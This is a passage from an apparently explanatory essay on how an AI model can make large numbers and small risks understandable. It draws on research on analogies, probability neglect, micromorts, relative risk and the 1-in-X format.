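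When people explained their choices in a follow-up, they cited relevance and familiarity about equally often as reasons for adding a comparison. In about a tenth of all responses, people said the number was already clear, and one called $1.5 million "easy to understand". An assistant should probably add comparisons only when the number isn't already clear.

Microsoft's *Perspectives Engine* brought comparisons to Word and PowerPoint as well as Bing. These tools still depended on databases of reference objects. In *Beyond Numbers*, Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead. They collected 138 published analogies, sorted them by type, and built AnalogyMate around GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model proposed familiar objects with their sizes, then checked its list and corrected errors such as a swimming pool 0.2 metres deep. Ordinary code did the division, because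 the model had made mistakes with it, and put the result into a template. The model then polished the wording.

Sixteen amateur designers came up with an average of five analogies using AnalogyMate and about four using web searches. One noticed that the system had wrongly illustrated a ratio of 900,000 to 1 by comparing the height of the Himalayas with that of a single step, which would make each step about a centimetre high. The designer still found the idea useful and said that accuracy was sometimes not a major concern for the audience. Chen and colleagues also report that the analogies improved comprehension, but the 80 people in that study rated their own understanding and did not have to recall or estimate anything.

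Current models know far more and calculate far better than GPT-3.5, and can carry out all these steps in one reply. There is little direct evidence on how well their comparisons convey size. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) examines model-written analogies for students and classrooms, but these explain scientific concepts, not quantities. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that researchers could read a number's size from a model's internal activity, but that the models did only slightly better than chance when asked to compare numbers written in different notations. Studies of internal activity usually rely on openly released models, so the leading assistants may do much better.

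### How comparisons fail, and how to check them

A comparison fails most plainly when the reader doesn't know the object. For example, Cao and colleagues' database included the total expenditure of a school district in Dufur, Oregon. A subtler problem is that people may know the object but not the property being compared. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study described the melting of Greenland's ice as 40,000 years of flow over Niagara Falls. Most readers can picture the falls, but few know how much water goes over them in a year. An assistant can ask itself whether this user could guess the relevant size to within a factor of two. It should also avoid objects that vary too much. A car, for example, can cost $15,000 or over $100,000. Being more specific can help, so a "two-storey house" is a better measure of height than a "house".

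Some comparisons replace one incomprehensible number with another. In one example collected by Chen and colleagues, the 75.6 trillion gallons of water added to the ocean each year become 114.4 million Olympic swimming pools. Hullman and colleagues treat multipliers (the number of copies of the familiar object) from 1 to 3 as the easiest to understand, apply a small penalty to those up to 10, and penalise larger ones increasingly. If the multiplier is above 10, an assistant should look for a larger object or another kind of explanation. Spread over the whole ocean, 75.6 trillion gallons would form a layer about 0.8 millimetres deep, which is easier to picture and more relevant to someone reading about sea level.

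A comparison can also use the wrong dimension. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. A sphere's surface area grows with the square of its width and its volume with the cube, so the Sun has about 12,000 times the Earth's surface area and about 1.3 million times its volume. It has only about 333,000 times the Earth's mass, because it is less dense. A reader who hears that the Sun is "109 times bigger" and thinks of volume will be wrong by a factor of about 12,000.

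This mistake is more likely when an analogy changes the kind of quantity, as about two-thirds of those that Chen and colleagues collected do. One compares Jeff Bezos's wealth to a finback whale and a middle-class American family's to a white blood cell. The whale is roughly a million times as long as the cell, and the fortunes differ by a similar factor. But people who picture a whale tend to think of its bulk, and its volume is something like a million cubed, or 10¹⁸, times the cell's. An assistant should name the property it is comparing, as in "109 times as wide", and check that what the reader is likely to picture has the same ratio.

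Even specialists find it hard to notice a wrong figure in a vivid phrase. Chaganty and Liang describe NASA's $17 billion budget as 0.1% of the US budget, but it was roughly 0.1% of GDP and closer to 0.5% of federal spending. Hullman and colleagues equate 55 inches with 46 crayons, which would make each crayon just over an inch long. A new crayon is about three and a half inches long, so the answer is nearer 15.

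Comparisons can also mislead when the two quantities cover different lengths of time. According to one quote in Cao and colleagues' experiment, ending certain health subsidies would add $194 billion to federal deficits over the coming decade. One comparison offered for this figure was "about 4% of the United States Federal budget in 2020". The division is correct, but it compares ten years of added deficits with one year's budget. The average added deficit per year would be about 0.4% of that budget.

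An assistant can catch division errors by multiplying the rounded multiplier by the object's size and checking that the result is close to the original quantity. Cao and colleagues allowed a 20% difference when they verified reference objects, which seems a reasonable limit here too. This check will not catch a wrong object size, so the assistant should look the size up rather than rely on memory. It should also write both quantities in the same notation, unit and time period before dividing. Units may need particular care, since *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that models use separate shortcuts for the number and for the unit.

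An accurate comparison can still bias how large a quantity seems. Chaganty and Liang's system described 10.5 million square feet, the floor area of what its owner called Asia's largest building, as half the area of an average farm. This makes the building seem small because people expect farms to be large. Bing described a 137-calorie scoop of ice cream as about 11 minutes of running, a comparison that people in a survey preferred to walking. Walking off the same scoop would take roughly half an hour, which makes it sound like a much bigger indulgence.

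No choice of object for a comparison is completely neutral. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call framing a natural and unavoidable part of communication. If one comparison makes a quantity seem large, an assistant can look for another accurate one that makes it seem small, and vice versa. If the two leave very different impressions, the assistant should give both, or choose the one most relevant to the user's decision.

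Finally, a comparison can suggest that two things are alike in ways that have nothing to do with size. The ice-cream example may imply that people have to earn their food by exercising. AnalogyMate compared 500,000 deaths from COVID-19 to about 100 times the number of passengers on a cruise ship. Some readers will find the mention of a holiday ship tasteless, and others may recall the outbreaks on cruise ships and conclude that travel caused many of the deaths. An assistant can test for this by asking what a reader would infer from the sentence without its numbers. Comparing one risk with another, which the next section discusses, raises the same problem.

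### Choosing a comparison for the deficit

These checks rule out several obvious comparisons for the user who asked about $2 trillion. A stack of that many one-dollar bills would reach more than halfway to the Moon, but few people have a feel for that distance, and height has nothing to do with borrowing. The money would also buy about 20,000 private jets at $100 million each, but 20,000 is itself a large number, and most people have never had to think about the price of a jet.

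The previous year's deficit is a better comparison. It was about $2.0 trillion over the same eleven months, so the multiplier is 1 and the periods match. Even a user who didn't know last year's figure learns that the deficit has not suddenly jumped. The comparison doesn't show whether $2 trillion is large, so the assistant may need a second one.

Government budgets are often compared to a household's. Dividing $4.8 trillion of revenue and $6.8 trillion of spending by 100 million gives a family that takes in $48,000, spends $68,000 and borrows the other $20,000. This preserves the ratios and makes the amounts familiar, but it also suggests that the government will soon run out of credit, as a family might. A national government can raise taxes and keep replacing old debt with new for generations, and economists disagree about how much it can safely borrow. An assistant can give the ratio without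 mentioning a family: "For every $100 the government took in, it spent about $142."

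## What helps people weigh a one-in-a-million risk?

The user with the new prescription has no reference point like last year's deficit for judging the risk. Few people know enough patients to learn from experience how often a 4-in-a-million event happens. People tend to treat such a chance as either zero or a serious threat, and they may need several well-chosen comparisons before they respond to its actual size.

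### Zero or a serious threat

When buying insurance, people may ignore a small risk or pay too much to cover it. A fair premium is roughly the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, so insuring against a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million should cost about $1. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes a laboratory experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey in which many people bid nothing to insure against unlikely losses. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the results as a threshold below which people treat the chance as zero and above which they will pay far more than the fair premium.

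*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) also found that many people would pay nothing for insurance while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers described the chance of a loss only vaguely, how worried people were mattered much more to what they would pay than how likely they thought the loss was. Making that chance a thousand times larger had almost no effect on the amount.

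The same split appears with floods. *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* cites research that found Swiss residents gave too much weight to the chance of a flood, while people in the Netherlands, where flooding is very unlikely, gave it too little. According to *High impact low probability events*, people often neglect rare disasters beforehand and overestimate the risk of similar ones afterwards. Tyszka and Zielonka (2020), in *Large Risks with Low Probabilities*, give the example of avian influenza. It had killed only a few hundred people by 2012, but after every few deaths, millions of people behaved as though they were very likely to catch it.

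An assistant therefore can't assume that every user exaggerates a tiny risk and needs reassurance. Someone who has decided that "1 in 250,000" means "never" may need to hear which symptoms to watch for.

### When fear crowds out the number

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for focusing on how bad an outcome would be and giving too little attention to how likely it is. In the standard demonstration, by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants imagined an experiment that might cost them $20 or give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median payment to avoid the $20 penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. The median payment to avoid the shock was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

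Sunstein looked for the same pattern at much smaller probabilities by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two probabilities and either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer. The table shows the average amounts.

| Description | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | $71 | $194 | 173% |
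| Gruesome | $133 | $241 | 81% |

A risk ten times as large should be worth about ten times as much to remove, but the payment less than tripled in both rows. The gruesome description seems to have made the students even less sensitive to the probability, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only about 20 students in each group. The list of amounts the students chose from also stopped at "$800 or more", so the experiment could not record very large differences.

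Probability can affect what people do while barely affecting how they feel. In another experiment that Sunstein describes, people stated the most they would pay for various risky investments. They offered less when a loss was more likely, but reported almost the same level of worry.

If the outcome frightens the user, restating the probability in another form may not help much. Sunstein suggests that a government trying to calm the public about a tiny risk may do better to change the subject, or to stress what people gain by accepting the risk. An assistant would be dodging the question if it changed the subject, but it could explain what a severe reaction involves and how doctors treat it, because part of the fear may come from not knowing what would happen.

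### Learning a chance from a page or from life

How people learn about a rare event also affects how they respond to it. They may read the possible outcomes and their chances (a decision from description) or work out the chances from what happens to them (a decision from experience). *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (Nie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with vaccination. Parents who read about a rare side effect may give it too much weight, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children without trouble may give it too little.

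Psychologists call these errors overweighting and underweighting. Someone who overweights a 1% chance may know that it is 1% but acts as though it were larger. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, when an outcome has a probability of 5% or less, the share of people who choose a given gamble differs by an average of 13.3 percentage points between those who read a description of the odds and those who learn them from experience.

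This is partly because people in these experiments typically try each option only 5 to 10 times before choosing. If an outcome has a 1% chance, about 90% of people who try ten times will never see it. The same problem arises in real life with much rarer events. A doctor who prescribes the drug in the opening question to 1,000 patients has only a 0.4% chance of seeing even one severe reaction.

Unlucky small samples explain only part of the gap, which remains even when researchers rule them out. Nie and colleagues made sure that every participant saw each outcome exactly as often as its probability implied. Participants who learned from experience estimated chances more accurately as frequencies than as percentages, which suggests that they remembered counts of events. Those who read the chances estimated small ones almost perfectly in either format.

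"Small" in that experiment meant 25% or less, which is up to 62,500 times the chance of the allergic reaction. No one has shown that the gap is the same size at one in a million. Still, an assistant might ask whether the user is about to start the drug or has taken it for years. A new patient has only the description of the risk and is more likely to worry too much. Someone who has taken the drug for hundreds of days without a problem may have stopped thinking about side effects, although an allergy is also less likely to appear after years of use.

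### Three chemical plants

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested what makes people notice the size of a very small chance. In one experiment, which Sunstein summarises, some participants read that the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant was 1 in 100,000, some read 1 in a million and others read 1 in 10 million. The three groups were willing to pay the same insurance premium on average, although a fair premium would be a hundred times higher at 1 in 100,000 than at 1 in 10 million.

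Willingness to pay was also basically the same at the less extreme probabilities of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, even though the first is again about a hundred times the last.

Each participant considered only one plant. Most educated people would presumably have ranked the three correctly if they had seen them together, but someone who sees "1 in a million" alone cannot tell whether that is good or bad for a chemical plant. Kunreuther and colleagues explain the results with evaluability, the psychologist Christopher Hsee's term for how easily people can judge a value without something to compare it with.

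The researchers then compared the plants with other risks, such as dying in a car accident, to see whether people could judge which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, with comparison scenarios that have different probabilities and evoke people's own feelings of risk. A statistic about car deaths alone gives readers another small number to evaluate, but someone who has driven on an icy mountain road and on a dry, empty one already feels the difference between two levels of danger and could judge which is closer to the risk of living near the plant.

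Showing people two probabilities side by side is often not enough to help them weigh the difference. Sunstein cites a survey in which more than 40% of respondents would pay no more for a much larger reduction in their risk of death than for a smaller one, even though they saw both. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. They could tell which reduction was larger, but didn't know how much more a reduction three times as large should be worth to them.

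Kunreuther's experiments are more relevant to one-in-a-million risks than most research in this field, since they go down to 1 in 10 million. But a premium is an indirect measure of understanding, because it also depends on income, trust in insurers and willingness to play along with an imaginary accident. A person could know that one plant is a hundred times safer than another and still think neither is worth insuring against. Real markets may also be more sensitive to differences in risk than individuals in surveys are. Sunstein notes that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious harm.

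When a user can't judge a small chance, an assistant should compare it with two risks, one clearly larger and one clearly smaller. A single comparison, such as "less likely than dying in a car accident this year", only sets an upper limit, so the chance could be anywhere below it.

### Counting in micromorts

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, introduced the unit so that people could compare small risks without strings of zeros. An activity's risk in micromorts is the number of deaths divided by the number of times people did it, multiplied by a million. The table gives some examples.

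| Activity | Deaths and exposure | Micromorts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100-mile car journey, Britain, 2024 data | 1 death per 370 million miles | 0.27 |
| One scuba dive, UK club members, 1998–2009 | 75 deaths in 14 million dives | 5.4 |
| One parachute jump, UK, 1994–2013 | 41 deaths in 4.86 million jumps | 8.4 |
| One BASE jump, Kjerag in Norway, 1995–2005 | 9 deaths in 20,850 jumps | 430 |

The allergic reaction cannot go straight into this table, because a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death and not every severe reaction is fatal. An assistant that described four severe reactions per million patients as "4 micromorts" would exaggerate the risk. Suppose that 1 in 100 such reactions is fatal, a figure invented for this example. The risk is then 0.04 micromorts, which at the British rate of 370 miles per micromort equals the risk of a 15-mile drive. Treating every reaction as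 a death would give nearly 1,500 miles.

The unit makes arithmetic easier, but Kunreuther's results suggest that a micromort figure on its own would mean little to most readers. "8.4 micromorts" is no easier to evaluate than "8.4 in a million". The other rows of the table help, but only if the reader has some feeling for those activities. Driving 100 miles is therefore a more useful comparison for most people than jumping off a Norwegian cliff, which very few have done.

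Averages can also be badly wrong for an individual. Estimates from December 2020 put the risk of death from a COVID-19 infection at about 20 micromorts for a ten-year-old and 150,000 for an 85-year-old, which is about 7,500 times as high.

Micromorts work best for immediate deaths. Howard also calculated that smoking 1.4 cigarettes carries one micromort, but smoking kills decades later, through cancer and heart disease. A smoker who reads that a cigarette is about as risky as a 260-mile drive may not realise that the risk from smoking builds up over a lifetime, while the risk from driving ends with the journey.

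### What a risk comparison leaves out

Two activities with the same number of micromorts can differ in ways people reasonably care about. Tyszka and Zielonka list several from decades of research by Paul Slovic and others. New risks frighten people more than familiar ones, and people accept a risk more readily when they feel in control of it. They also fear a hazard that could kill many people at once more than one that kills the same number one at a time. Slovic found that many of these features belong to a broader factor he called dread.

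The best-known objection to risk comparisons concerns consent. Suppose a factory manager assures residents that the factory's emissions are less dangerous than their drive to work. The comparison may be correct, but it doesn't show that the risk is fair. The residents chose to drive, and doing so lets them earn a living, whereas the factory imposes its emissions on them and keeps the profit. Residents who wanted to know why they should bear any risk at all will feel dismissed.

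Some researchers conclude that lay people have a "rival rationality" and count things that experts leave out. Sunstein agrees in part, but argues that when people fear shark attacks or terrorism far more than experts do, much of the difference comes from probability neglect. The two explanations call for different answers. Someone who objects to an imposed risk needs to know who decided and what the alternatives are, while someone who greatly overestimates the risk needs the number. If an assistant doesn't know which explanation applies, it can give the number first and ask what worries the user most.

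The unit of exposure, such as a year or a single trip, also matters. One parachute jump carries 8.4 micromorts, and a British driver who covers 7,400 miles a year takes on about 20. A jump is therefore less than half as dangerous as a year of driving, but about a hundred times as dangerous as the 30-mile drive to the airfield, which carries only 0.08 micromorts. For someone deciding how to spend Saturday, the second comparison is the relevant one, because they would take both risks that day.

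In simulation experiments that Sunstein summarises, Peter Sandman and colleagues tested how far comparisons can reduce alarm. People read about radiation either from nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, or from radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses and usually provokes little. People responded to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 the same way as to one of 1 in a million. When the two hazards were equally risky, people saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat and were more inclined to act. Outrage had practically as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, and nearly as large an effect as a 2,000-fold difference even after the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk.

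The comparisons reduced the effect of outrage slightly, from 3.6 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. But Sandman's team also found that it matters a lot who makes the comparison. Explanations from the distrusted source of the problem might not help much, whereas a trusted, neutral source could considerably reduce people's alarm by comparing the risk with background levels, or by giving several comparisons and a level at which to act. (Such lists of comparisons are often shown in a chart called a risk ladder.) An assistant has an advantage over the factory manager because it did not create the hazard, but it will lose that advantage if users suspect it of defending the manufacturer.

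Talking about a tiny risk can also make people more worried, even when most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance. Sunstein thinks this is because discussion makes the outcome easier to picture. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, people who received a high and a low estimate of the same danger gave more weight to the high one, whether it came from industry or from government. These results are a reason to keep the answer short when a user asks whether 1 in 250,000 is a lot, and to leave out a long description of anaphylaxis.

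For a medicine, the most useful comparison is usually with the other options, such as a different drug or leaving the illness untreated. The user accepts all these risks for the same purpose, so the comparison is unlikely to sound dismissive. If the assistant doesn't yet know what the drug is for, it could write: "Severe reactions are rare, affecting about 4 in every million people who take this drug. If you've ever reacted badly to it or a similar one, your own risk may be much higher, so speak to your pharmacist before you take it. If you tell me what it's for, I can compare this with the risks of the alternatives."

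### Forty thousand car trips

As with the daily tablets in the first section, a risk that is negligible once can add up over many repeats. If the chance of an accident on one trip is *p*, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p*. If the trips are independent, the chance of avoiding an accident on all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *n* × *p* is well below 1, this is close to *n* × *p*, which is easier to work out in one's head.

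In 1978, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein used this reasoning to explain why so few Americans wore seat belts. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 3.5 million per car trip and the chance of a disabling injury at about 1 in 100,000. Over the 40,000 trips a person might make in fifty years, those chances rise to about 1.1% and 33%. The shortcut *n* × *p* gives 40% for the injury, because it is accurate only when the total is small.

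Slovic and colleagues found that people were more favourable to seat belts when they saw the lifetime risk of driving rather than the risk of a single trip. Sunstein cites a study in which people learned that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Drivers' own experience is also a poor guide, because nearly every trip ends safely with or without a belt, so wearing one seems to bring only discomfort.

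These figures date from the 1970s, and roads have become much safer. At the 2024 British rate, a person who travels 400,000 miles by car in a lifetime has about a 0.11% chance of dying in a crash, a tenth of the old American figure. The calculation also assumes that everyone is an average driver who faces the same risk on every trip. Someone who drives drunk on Saturday nights has a much higher lifetime risk.

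The period a risk figure covers should match the decision. Adding up the risk of many trips can be a way to frighten people, just as adding up ten years of spending can make a budget look enormous. A lifetime figure is appropriate for wearing a seat belt, because the habit covers every trip. A person deciding whether to take one flight to a wedding should hear the risk of that flight. For a drug taken for six months, the relevant figure is the six-month risk, and the assistant should check whether the published rate already covers the whole course before multiplying it.

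The term "100-year flood" causes a related confusion. It means a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, but many people take it to mean one that comes once a century. After a bad one, some residents conclude that they are safe for the next 99 years. If the climate and the river stay the same, the chance next year is still 1%. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Over a full century it is 63%, so more than a third of centuries would pass without one.

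Levees can create what Tyszka and Zielonka describe as a safety illusion, in which owners of property behind a levee ignore the risk that remains. An assistant explaining a flood map could avoid the term "100-year flood" and say, "There's a 1% chance of a flood this high in any one year. Over 30 years, that adds up to about a 1 in 4 chance. A flood last year doesn't make one next year any less likely."

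### "Doubles the risk"

News reports about small risks often describe a change in the risk. In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, "third-generation" contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older ones. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. Many women were alarmed and stopped taking the pill. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either type of pill, so women who stopped taking the pill to avoid a clot and then became pregnant had increased their risk.

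The same change can be put in several ways, and most of them leave something out:

| Form | Wording | What the reader still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative risk | "The newer pill doubles the risk" | How rare clots are |
| Absolute difference | "One extra clot for every 7,000 women" | How common clots were to begin with |
| Number needed to harm | "7,000 women would have to switch for one more to have a clot" | How common clots were to begin with |
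| Both absolute risks | "2 in 7,000 women instead of 1 in 7,000" | Only how this compares with other risks, such as pregnancy |

The Making Numbers Meaningful review calls such judgements difference tasks, because the reader has to assess the gap between two chances. It found that a relative difference sways people's intentions more than a pair of absolute chances does, which fits the reaction to the 1995 warning.

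The number needed to harm has a counterpart for benefits, the number needed to treat. It is the number of people who must take a treatment for one of them to benefit, and it equals 1 divided by the absolute difference in risk. If a drug cuts the chance of a stroke from 3% to 2%, the difference is 0.01 and the number needed to treat is 100. If another drug cuts the chance of a rare complication from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, the number needed to treat is a million, even though "halves the risk" sounds better than the first drug's one-third reduction.

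Doctors find the number needed to treat convenient for comparing drugs, but it is awkward for everyone else because it gets larger as the benefit gets smaller. A reader who assumes that a bigger number means a better treatment will rank two drugs in the wrong order. Like the 1-in-X format, the measure keeps the numerator at 1 and changes the denominator. A number needed to treat of 100 could also suggest that 99 of the 100 patients gain nothing, when in some cases the treatment delays an illness a little for many of them.

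When a user asks about a headline that uses "doubles", an assistant should find the starting risk and give both chances out of the same total. It can then explain the headline: "Out of every 7,000 women, about 1 on the older pill gets a clot, compared with 2 on the newer one. That's what 'doubles' means here." If it can't find the starting risk, it should say that nobody can tell from "doubles" alone whether the change is worth worrying about. It should also tell the user not to stop a medicine before speaking to a doctor or pharmacist.

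A change in risk that hardly matters to one patient can still matter to a regulator. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 500,000 risk, which an individual can sensibly ignore but would affect 400 people in a population of 200 million. If a million women had switched from the older pill to the newer one, about 140 more would have had clots. The committee therefore had good reason to tell doctors about the difference, even though each woman's risk remained small.

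## Is a chance clearer as a percentage, as 1 in X or as a count per thousand?

The 1995 warning about the contraceptive pill could have given the newer pill's risk as 2 in 7,000, 1 in 3,500 or 0.03%. Guides to explaining risk often recommend frequencies, which are counts of people, because a count is supposedly easier to think about than a percentage. But "frequency" can mean several things. The 1-in-X format fixes the top number at 1 and varies the total, as in 1 in 20. A fixed-denominator frequency is a count out of 100, 1,000 or another power of ten, as in 5 in 100. Natural frequencies are sets of linked counts from one population, which people can use to work out what a positive medical test means. Much of the reputation of frequencies comes from experiments on natural frequencies, but those experiments have little bearing on how to write a single chance.

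### Grading 1,119 findings

Making Numbers Meaningful, the systematic review behind the table of outcomes in the first section, is the broadest test of this advice. The reviewers split its 316 articles into 1,119 findings, each covering one comparison between formats on one outcome (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025, *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*). An experiment that compares three formats on three outcomes therefore produces nine findings.

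Two experts scored each finding from 1 to 10 for credibility, considering such things as the sample size, the statistics and whether the formats were truly comparable. A score of 7 or more counted as high and 4.5 to 6.5 as moderate, and the reviewers left anything lower out of their conclusions. They then graded each group of similar findings:

| Grade | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Several findings, at least some of high credibility, that nearly all agree |
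| Moderate | Several moderate findings that nearly all agree, or a more mixed group that includes better ones |
| Weak | Several moderate findings with mixed results, or a single finding of high credibility |
| Insufficient | Too few credible findings, or significant effects in opposite directions |

"Strong" therefore describes how consistently a result appears in good experiments, not how large the effect is. Experiments that consistently find no difference can also get this grade.

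Most of the evidence on the outcomes closest to comprehension was weak or insufficient. Ancker and colleagues explain that researchers had often compared similar formats but measured different things. One team might ask people to repeat a number and another might ask them to calculate with it, and both would call the result "understanding". Some articles didn't make clear whether people could still see the number when they answered.

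There is no good evidence that people generally remember "5 in 100" better than "5%", or calculate with it more accurately. In one experiment, people were better at finding percentages than counts per 1,000 in a table of drug facts. Another found slightly better recall for counts than for percentages, a third found the reverse, and two more found no difference between the formats they compared. The reviewers graded this evidence as insufficient. For calculation, three findings favoured percentages, one favoured counts with a common total, and several showed no difference.

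### 1 in 20, 5% and 5 in 100

The evidence is much better on how large a chance seems. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people see a chance as larger, and worry about it more, when it is written as 1 in X than as a percentage or a fixed-denominator frequency. Of 22 findings, 16 showed this effect, two of them only at some levels of probability and in some emotional states.

The 1-in-X format may also influence decisions. Two high-credibility findings showed that it had a stronger effect on what people intended to do, while one moderate-credibility finding showed no difference, so the reviewers graded the evidence as moderate. However, people who intend to refuse a drug may still take it, and the reviewers found little research on actual behaviour.

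Percentages and frequencies with a fixed denominator, such as counts per thousand, seem to give much more similar impressions of how likely something is. Five direct comparisons, one of high credibility and four of moderate, found no significant difference in perceived probability. A sixth did find one, but it presented the counts in a paragraph and the percentages in a table, so the layout could have caused the difference. The reviewers graded the evidence of no difference as strong, though none of these experiments measured worry.

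Later experiments complicate this conclusion. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, published in 2021 after the review's search had ended, tested four ways of writing the same risk. Perceived risk was 11 percentage points higher for a count out of 100 than for a percentage, 13 points higher for a count out of 1,000, and 30 points higher for 1 in X. The difference between 5% and 5 in 100 may therefore be real but too small for the earlier experiments to detect. It may also depend on the reader. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, cite evidence that frequencies seem larger than percentages especially to people with low numeracy.

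Both the review and the COVID-19 experiments found that the 1-in-X format raises perceived probability most. They disagree about the smaller difference between percentages and counts such as "5 in 100". An assistant will probably remove more distortion by always avoiding "1 in 20" than by choosing carefully between "5%" and "5 in 100".

Bonner and colleagues wrote their 2021 guidance for makers of patient decision aids, on behalf of an international group that sets standards for these aids. They advise against the 1-in-X format because decision aids should not push patients towards an option. They describe the format's effect as "small but consistent" and report that it is no more common among people with low numeracy, so an assistant can't assume that users who are good with numbers are unaffected. The nine experts wrote the guidance from their knowledge of the research, without a systematic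 search. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues later checked the 35 recommendations on presenting probabilities in the guidance and a companion paper against the review. They found no evidence that contradicted the recommendations and strong support for avoiding 1-in-X, but the evidence for many of the others was incomplete.

Findings on which format users prefer are mixed, so they don't give an assistant a consistent basis for choosing one. People preferred percentages to 1 in X in two findings, preferred 1 in X in another, and liked seeing both together in a fourth. One experiment found that people trusted the information equally in either format.

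### Paying too little attention to the total

Psychologists often explain the effects of frequency formats with denominator neglect, the tendency to notice how many people are affected and pay too little attention to how many there are in total. Kimihiko Yamagishi gave the best-known demonstration in 1997. People rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100. The second death rate is nearly twice the first.

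The same thing can happen when money is at stake. In a 1994 experiment, Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a prize for drawing a red bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 9 red beans out of 100 over one with 1 out of 10, although this lowered their chance of winning from 10% to 9%.

Denominator neglect doesn't appear in every experiment. Ancker and colleagues reviewed nine findings on changing the total and graded them as inconsistent. Yamagishi's results show the effect, but in several other experiments perceived probability stayed the same when the total changed. Highlighting the total, as an assistant might by writing "**1,000**" in bold, may not solve the problem. In one experiment, researchers printed the total in bold red next to a picture of the people affected, and the chance seemed just as large as it did without the highlighting.

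Denominator neglect also can't easily explain the 1-in-X effect. If readers looked mainly at the first number, 1 in 20 should seem smaller than 5 in 100, but in the experiments the 1-in-X version seemed larger.

Emotion might explain the 1-in-X effect better. "1 in 20" suggests one particular person, and charity research has found that people sympathise more with a single identified victim than with a group. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* considers this explanation after finding the effect in judgements about immigration. It also cites a study in which readers judged a psychiatric patient more dangerous when told that 10 of every 100 such patients would commit violence than when told that the chance was 10%. Unlike a percentage, a count may bring to mind people doing harm. But a growth rate has no victim, so sympathy is unlikely to be the whole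 explanation.

People who see both formats could also be reacting to the contrast between them. Pighin and colleagues (2023) discuss a donation study in which more people chose the appeal written as 1 in X, and gave more to it on average. They point out that earlier experiments on the 1-in-X effect showed each person only one format and one probability, so a direct comparison can't have caused the effect there. Chat users also usually see one number in one format.

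### When the bigger number is the smaller risk

Suppose the user with the new prescription could instead take a different drug with a 1 in 40,000 chance of a severe allergic reaction (also a made-up figure). The first drug's chance is 1 in 250,000, which is a smaller risk written with a larger number, so a hurried reader could easily pick the wrong drug.

Even a reader who can tell which chance is larger will have trouble judging the difference between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 250,000. Subtracting 40,000 from 250,000 doesn't give the answer, so the reader has to calculate 1/40,000 − 1/250,000, which is about 1 in 47,600. As counts per million, the chances are 25 and 4, and the difference is 21.

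The 1-in-X format has the same flaw as miles per gallon, because X is the inverse of the risk, just as miles per gallon is the inverse of the fuel used per mile. Cutting a risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 raises X by 10 and prevents 50 cases in every 1,000 people, while cutting it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 raises X by 100 but prevents only 5.

Experiments support this reasoning most clearly for calculation. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* that people calculate differences between chances more easily from counts out of a fixed total than from 1-in-X figures. Ancker and colleagues also found strong evidence that people calculate more accurately when the totals match. For example, people do better with 25 in 1,000 and 50 in 1,000 than with 1 in 40 and 1 in 20.

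The evidence that format matters is weaker when people only have to pick the larger of two chances. In two experiments, people did this better when both chances were given out of the same total than when they were given as 1 in X. Two other experiments found no difference, and in one of those, people did better with 1 in X than with percentages. Some readers may know that a bigger X means a smaller chance, which is enough to rank two risks but doesn't show how far apart they are.

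Even if an assistant does the subtraction itself, matching totals are worth using because they let the user check the answer at a glance. Bonner and colleagues recommend using the same format and the same total for every option and outcome. This also applies across a conversation. If an assistant gives one drug's risk as 0.5% and later gives another's as 1 in 400, the user has to convert one of them to see that the second risk is half the first.

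### What a positive test means

Natural frequencies solve a different problem. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people has a disease. A test detects 99% of the people who have it, but wrongly flags 1% of the people who don't. If a person with no symptoms tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

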